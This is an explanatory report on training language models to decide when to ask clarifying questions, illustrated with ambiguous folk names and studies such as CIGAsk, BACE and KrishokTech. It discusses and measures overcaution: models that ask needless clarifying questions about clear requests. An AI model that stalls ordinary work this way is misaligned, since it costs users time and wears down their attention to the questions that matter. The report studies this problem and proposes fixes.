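Frequent unnecessary questions waste time and could also make the important ones less useful. People who have confirmed ten times that they mean the ordinary robin may start replying without reading, as many do with cookie notices. If more than about 17 percent of the people with poison hemlock carelessly answered "the conifer", the hemlock question would no longer be worth asking. This is speculation about how people would behave.

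People often prefer to guess and let the other person correct them, as the human builders in the Minecraft study did, so a chatbot that asked about every ambiguous name would be fussier than a human partner.

How much users mind being asked a question is the least certain number in the calculation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user or developer set the penalty for asking, and their simulated users always reply. They also tried an inattentive simulated user, and they checked the simulation against human judgments, which agreed with it on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. That check didn't measure irritation, and they name tests with real users as an important next step. The burden on users probably varies a lot, since tapping one of two pictures of robins takes less effort than typing a reply, and a botanist may welcome a question that annoys someone in a hurry.

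These arguments are strong against asking about robins, but asking about hemlock would be worthwhile even if the loss from asking were five times as large. The arguments are also weaker when one reply can settle many later questions. Suppose a user is going to ask ten questions about the robins in their garden, at the original odds of 0.95 to 0.05. If the model answers about the American robin each time without asking, the total expected loss is 0.5. Asking once where the garden is brings a loss of only 0.1, provided the model can still use the reply later, so the question that wasn't worth asking about a single egg becomes worth asking at the start.

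## Training models and building systems that ask

A clarifying question helps only after the user answers it, but developers usually train chat models on judgments made before that point. In *preference training*, a rater reads a conversation and picks the better of two possible next replies. The developer then adjusts the model to make replies like the chosen one more likely.

### Rating a question by what follows it

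Suppose raters compare two replies to "What colour are a robin's eggs?" The first is "They are blue" and the second is "Do you mean the American or the European robin?" A rater who has the American robin in mind will probably pick the first, since it is correct and answers the question immediately. A rater who has the European robin in mind may pick the second, but only if they notice that the first is about another bird. If most raters think of the American robin, the model learns to assume one meaning without saying so.

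Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why models so often presuppose a single interpretation. Their method continues the conversation before rating the reply:

1. It starts with an ambiguous question and several simulated users, each with a different interpretation in mind.
2. If a possible reply is a clarifying question, the simulated users respond to it and the model then gives each of them a final answer.
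3. The method compares the final answers with what each user wanted, and prefers the reply that led to the best results.

Zhang and colleagues give the example "Who is the highest paid football player?" Answering with Cristiano Ronaldo fails a user who meant American football, and answering with Joe Burrow fails one who meant soccer. If the model asks about the time period, the user replies "Currently" and the model still answers Ronaldo, so asking that question is no better than answering immediately. Asking which sport the user means leads to the right player for both users, so it becomes the preferred reply.

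On question-answering tests, models trained this way did better than models trained on ratings of single replies. Zhang and colleagues also used the method to train models to decide when a question was worth asking. The results fit their explanation but don't prove that single-reply ratings are why released models rarely ask. The models Su and Cardie tested were also bad at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, and better ratings might not fix that.

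### Scoring each question separately

A preference between two replies records which was better, but not how much a question helped. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives each clarifying question its own score. Its method, CIGAsk, uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many responses and training favours those that earn a higher reward.

In each attempt, the model can ask up to three clarifying questions before it answers. GPT-4o plays the user, with a prompt that contains the intended meaning but forbids it from giving away the answer. The model makes five attempts at the same question, and training moves it towards the attempts that earned more than the others. The reward for an attempt with one clarifying question is:

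reward = *F* + 0.3 × *IG* + *B*

*F* measures how closely the words of the final answer match the correct answer, from 0 to 1. *IG*, the information gain, measures how much the user's reply helped:

*IG* = log *P*(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log *P*(correct answer | conversation without it)

The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model. Suppose the simulated user means the European robin, and the frozen copy gives "white with brown freckles" a probability of 0.1. If the model asks which robin the user means and the reply raises this to 0.6, *IG* is log 6, or about 1.8, which adds 0.54 to the reward. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user just repeats the question, the probability hardly changes, so asking adds almost nothing to the reward. Training limits *IG* to between −0.5 and 2, so one question can add at most 0.6.

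The last term, *B*, depends on whether human annotators labeled the original question ambiguous:

| Annotators' label | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Asking instead of answering gains 0.6 on an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 on a clear one. On its own, this term therefore favours asking when the question has more than a one-in-three chance of being ambiguous. Unlike the decision rule, it does not account for harm.

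The main test used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. In one example, the user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" and the table has figures for two years. An untrained model asked for more context, learned nothing and gave a wrong total. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5:

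| Method | F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Supervised training only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk without *B* | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without *IG* | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

With only a prompt, the model asked about clear questions more often than ambiguous ones. Supervised training, in which the model imitates example conversations, improved its answers but never made it ask. Without the extra reward *B*, the model rarely asked, and its questions failed about twice as often. It also sometimes wrote a question and then the user's reply. Without the other extra reward, *IG*, it still asked often, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

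CIGAsk still asks for clarification too often in this version. About 16 percent of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so at these rates it would ask for clarification on about 36 of every hundred questions, 22 of them unnecessarily. But the problem depends on the model. When Li and colleagues used the same method on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, it asked for clarification on about 81 percent of the ambiguous questions and only 3 percent of the clear ones, with an F1 score of 0.774.

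The ambiguous general-knowledge questions in AmbigNQ, which Min and colleagues collected, are closer to folk names than financial tables are. On these questions, CIGAsk gave the exact answer 51 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent after supervised training alone. Much of that gain comes from having the user's reply, which a model that never asks can't get. But the result shows that a fairly small model can learn to ask questions whose replies it can use.

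### Learning when to stop asking

Some folk names take more than one question to resolve. Someone with a root called ginseng might have to say where they bought it and then what the label lists. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, studied this kind of problem using shopping conversations. A customer might ask "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets, and the model has to work out which one they mean.

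The model receives a list of possible items, with details such as brand, price and position but not colour. It can ask up to three questions, each about one detail, and a scripted customer always answers correctly. The model gains 1 point for naming the right item, and loses 1 point for naming a wrong one and 0.1 for each question it asks. An "oracle" program that knows the right item works out how many questions each case needs. Of the 2,483 test cases, 1,701 need none.

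Before training, the model asked a question in 51.9 percent of the cases that needed none, and asked nothing in 73.9 percent of the ambiguous ones. These figures are a poor measure of whether it asked for clarification at the right times, because it rarely asked for clarification at all. Its prompt told it only to respond to the customer as a shopping assistant, and the scoring counted any reply that ended in a question mark as a question. In a smaller set of cases, 368 opening replies counted as questions, of which 234 were offers or follow-ups, such as offering to add an item to the cart, and only six asked which item the customer meant.

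Khebour and Krishnaswamy then trained the same model in four ways. Supervised training taught it to copy the oracle's decisions. The other three methods started from that trained model and used reinforcement learning:

| Training | Average reward | Right number of questions when two needed | Right number when three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.938 | 89% | 67% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 70% | 35% |
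| ArCHer | 0.918 | 65% | 34% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 85% | 83% |

All four learned to ask at least one question in nearly every ambiguous case and none in the clear ones, but they differed in when they stopped asking. GRPO and ArCHer often stopped one question too soon and guessed between two remaining items. Such a guess has an expected reward of zero, while one more question that identifies the item leads to a reward of 0.9.

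GRPO scores a whole conversation and gives every turn the same credit, so it rewards a redundant question as much as a useful one in the same conversation. In one of the five GRPO training runs, the model stopped asking second questions partway through. ArCHer estimates the value of each turn, but it also tended to stop one question too early.

Supervised training also treats an unnecessary question and a wrong answer as equally bad, because both depart from the oracle's decisions. If questions became more burdensome, the model would go on asking as before. Another weakness is that it needs many examples of the oracle's decisions. With 150 training cases, the model already asked a first question at the right times, but it found the right item in only 33 percent of a sample of cases that needed two or more questions. This rose to 71 percent with about 11,000 training cases and 88 percent with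 nearly 30,000.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy's BACE leaves the supervised model unchanged and has it write both a question and an answer at each turn. A separate component tracks which items are still possible and learns to choose between the question and the answer. After about 19 hours of training on one graphics processor, more than 99 percent of its decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item remained.

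Supervised training worked here but failed in the CIGAsk study, probably because this model could see the list of possible items. When a case was clear, the list had only one item, so the model could tell whether to ask by counting. Someone who asks about a robin doesn't supply a list, but a system could make one by looking up the name, which might make ambiguity much easier to judge.

The rule that BACE learned would ask too many questions about folk names, because the answer can be the same for different referents. This already happens in one of the shopping cases, where a customer asks about sizes and five of the eight possible items are the same jacket in the same sizes. After one question about the brand, only those five are left. A real assistant could apparently have listed the sizes at that point, but the game required two more questions to find out which of the identical jackets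 the customer meant.

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing two versions of the same conversation, one in which the model asks a question and one in which it continues without asking. The question is valued only by the difference it makes to the final result. In the paper's example, a traveller must choose between two flights on the same airline. Asking when they need to arrive can affect the choice, but asking which airline they prefer can't, even though the answer reveals something about them.

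### Users who don't know what they mean

The simulated users in these studies have access to the right answer. GPT-4o's prompt contains the intended meaning, and the scripted customer reads the correct detail from a database. A real user holding a root called fangji may know only the name the shop gave it.

Li and colleagues unintentionally tested something like this when they replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller model as the simulated user. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, the smaller model's replies matched the intended meaning only once. When asked which expense it meant, for example, it named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. A model trained with this simulated user asked for clarification on only 46 percent of ambiguous questions, down from 87 percent, and its F1 score fell to 0.677.

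Asking less makes sense if users really can't answer, but a user who can't name their plant may still be able to describe it. A model trained with confused users might stop asking before it learns to ask for a description. *Asking What Matters*, a study of software engineering tasks, concludes that a good question has to be relevant to the task and one the user can realistically answer. A simulated user for folk names should therefore know what the plant looks like and where it came from, but not its scientific name.

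Some evidence suggests that training with simulated users helps real people. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model to ask about details missing from a request for a picture. They then had 76 people try to recreate a photograph by describing it and answering the model's questions. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture with the trained model, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and the results were closer to the photograph. Each question was about 21 words longer, but the rounds were still faster overall.

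The participants could look at the photograph the whole time, so they could check any detail they were asked about, as someone with the plant in front of them could. The results apply less to someone who remembers a plant from childhood or has only a packet of powder.

The labels are another problem, because CIGAsk penalises the model for asking about anything that annotators considered clear. If the annotators all came from northern India, where *brahmi* generally means *Centella asiatica*, they could easily label a question about brahmi as clear. The model would then lose 0.3 points each time it asked which plant the user meant, and it would learn to ignore the Keralan meaning. The training would make the model worse for people in Kerala than if nobody had labelled the question.

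Li and colleagues, who tested only in English, acknowledge that their model may behave unevenly for groups who phrase things differently, and recommend adjusting the size of the bonus for each group of users. That would change how often the model asks in general, but it wouldn't correct the label on brahmi.

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) avoids annotators by having several models answer the same question, grouping their answers by meaning, and treating a wide spread as a sign that the question needs clarifying. This could work for a name whose meanings are all well known. But if every model takes "robin" to mean the American robin, they will all answer that a robin's eggs are blue, and the question will look clear. Yang and colleagues recognise that models can agree even when essential information is missing, so they have another model judge whether the question is complete, but that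 model could favour the same meaning.

### A fixed rule for farmers in Bangladesh

Developers can also write the rule themselves instead of training a model to learn it. In *KrishokTech*, Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026) built an adviser for Bengali-speaking farmers that won't search for a treatment until the crop is specified. If a farmer writes that the leaves have yellow spots and asks which pesticide to use, the system shows a set of crops to choose from and some non-chemical advice. If the farmer picks potato, it searches for guidance on potatoes.

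A program makes this decision without a language model, by comparing the words of the question with lists of crops, symptoms and types of request. Reza and colleagues tested it on 200 real questions from farmers, half of them from public Facebook groups. It stopped all 30 that named no crop and let through all 170 that named one. A language model making the same decision stopped 10 percent of the questions, so it missed at least a third of those without a crop.

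The rule checks only whether a farmer has named a crop, so a word that refers to one crop in Sylhet and another in Rangpur would pass. The program matched the correct crop in 95.5 percent of the 200 questions, so a question can also pass with the wrong crop attached.

A search can return passages about the wrong crop even when the system knows the right one. For 400 difficult test questions, the search returned at least one passage about another crop 36.5 percent of the time. Adding the correct crop to the search reduced this only to 30.3 percent. A final filter that removes passages about other crops reduced it to zero, but the filter and the test used the same list of crop names. When Reza and colleagues read the titles in 30 sets of results, four sets still included passages about plants missing from the list, such as carrot and sweet potato. A system that asks the user what a folk name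 refers to therefore has to keep applying the answer in the steps that follow.

The system also asks when a farmer's words and picture conflict. If a farmer uploads a photograph of a rice leaf and asks about potato blight, it withholds chemical advice until the farmer chooses one crop. It caught 53 of 54 such conflicts based on farmers' questions and raised no false alarms when the picture matched the question. A similar check could help when someone calls a plant wild carrot but their photograph looks like poison hemlock.

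Reza and colleagues tested informal wording on dangerous requests rather than crop names. They wrote 85 requests using Bengali in Latin letters, phonetic spellings such as "parakwat" for the weedkiller paraquat, and indirect phrasing. A filter that recognised only formal English and Bengali script caught one of them. The system, which converted the informal wording to standard terms first, caught all 85 and flagged none of 15 harmless questions.

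This shows how badly a word list can fail when it contains only formal language. It is weaker evidence that the system understands dialects, because the researchers wrote the test requests themselves and could include variants that the system already supported. The adviser also has settings for standard Bengali and five regional varieties, including Sylheti and Chittagonian. These settings add local synonyms from a list, and Reza and colleagues have not measured the settings' accuracy.

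### A check for folk names

A system for folk names could combine a lookup with a rule like KrishokTech's. Before answering a question about a plant, animal or food, it would take these steps:

1. Find the folk name and convert spelling variants to a standard form.
2. Look up every taxon recorded under that name, not just the best match.
3. Remove taxa that don't fit the user's region, if the region is known and relevant.
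4. Work out the answer to the user's question for each remaining taxon.
5. If the answers agree, give the answer. If they differ, use the decision rule to choose between stating an assumption, listing the readings, warning the user and asking.

Here is how it might handle some of the names discussed so far:

| Question | Taxa left after step 3 | Do the answers differ? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
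| What colour are a robin's eggs? (from Leeds) | European robin | Only one answer | Answer, naming the bird |
| What colour are a robin's eggs? (no location) | Several robins | Yes, harmlessly | State an assumption or list the readings |
| Do people in Mersin put kantaron on wounds? | Four species of *Hypericum* | No | Answer |
| Can I eat the agu growing here? (from Mersin) | A wild arum and oleander | Yes, dangerously | Warn, then ask what the plant looks like |
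| Is the fangji in this packet safe? | At least five species | Yes, dangerously | Warn |

Step 4 keeps the system from asking every time a name has two meanings. It also catches ambiguity that nobody could see from the question alone. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) studies questions that seem clear until a search turns up several referents. In its example, a user asks whether "the language that descended from Common Brittonic" is still spoken. The user assumes there is only one, but the search finds Welsh, Breton and Cornish.

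He and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to spot these cases. Given the search results, it correctly classified all 196 test questions, 46 of which were ambiguous. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had only instructions, recognised 91 percent of the ambiguous questions but also flagged 27 percent of the clear ones for clarification. The trained model's result is encouraging because Su and Cardie found that search results made untrained models ask even less. Search results can apparently help a model notice several referents if it has been trained to look for them.

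The training data included *hard negatives*, questions that look ambiguous but aren't. For instance, "this division" is clear if the user has already mentioned working in the Northeast division. Without such examples, the model did much worse on borderline cases. A similar set for folk names should include a question about "the robin" from someone who has already mentioned Leeds.

He and colleagues also vary the wording with the number of options. For two or three, the model gives a short answer for each and asks which one the user means. For about four to eight, it only lists the options, and for more it asks an open question. With two robins, the model would answer for both, while with 26 ginsengs it would ask an open question. Even when GPT-5.6 Sol rightly asked for clarification after a search, it named only 64 percent of the expected options on average, compared with 91 percent for the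 small trained model. Taking the options from a database would make the system depend less on which ones the model mentions.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole check on folk names, and every step can fail. Step 2 depends on records that are often incomplete, as Solazzo and colleagues found in Angola. If the database has only one of a name's meanings, the check will miss the ambiguity. If it has none, the system should tell the user so instead of letting a model supply a plausible species, as happened in Teich and colleagues' lookup experiment.

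The region filter could remove the right taxon. It suits wild birds, which mostly stay within a known range, but not dried herbs, which traders ship around the world. For "yam", the relevant region may be where the user learned the word. It would be safer to rank the taxa by region and never remove a poisonous one just because it seems unlikely.

Step 4 depends on the model being able to answer the question about each taxon. Tang and colleagues found that even strong models can give only some of the possible answers to an ambiguous question, and obscure plants are probably harder. If the model has no reliable information about one of the taxa, the system should assume that the answers may differ.

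These errors add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the database includes the intended taxon 90 percent of the time, the region filter keeps it 95 percent of the time, and the model answers correctly about it 90 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three steps succeed in only 77 percent of cases. A test of the check should measure each step separately, because a missing name and a bad filter need different repairs.

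A missing name is at least easy to add. KrishokTech keeps its farming guidance outside the language model, and when Reza and colleagues removed ten passages and put them back, rebuilding the search index took about 0.2 seconds. If someone in Kerala reported that a folk-name database lacked their meaning of brahmi, its maintainers could also add it without retraining the model.
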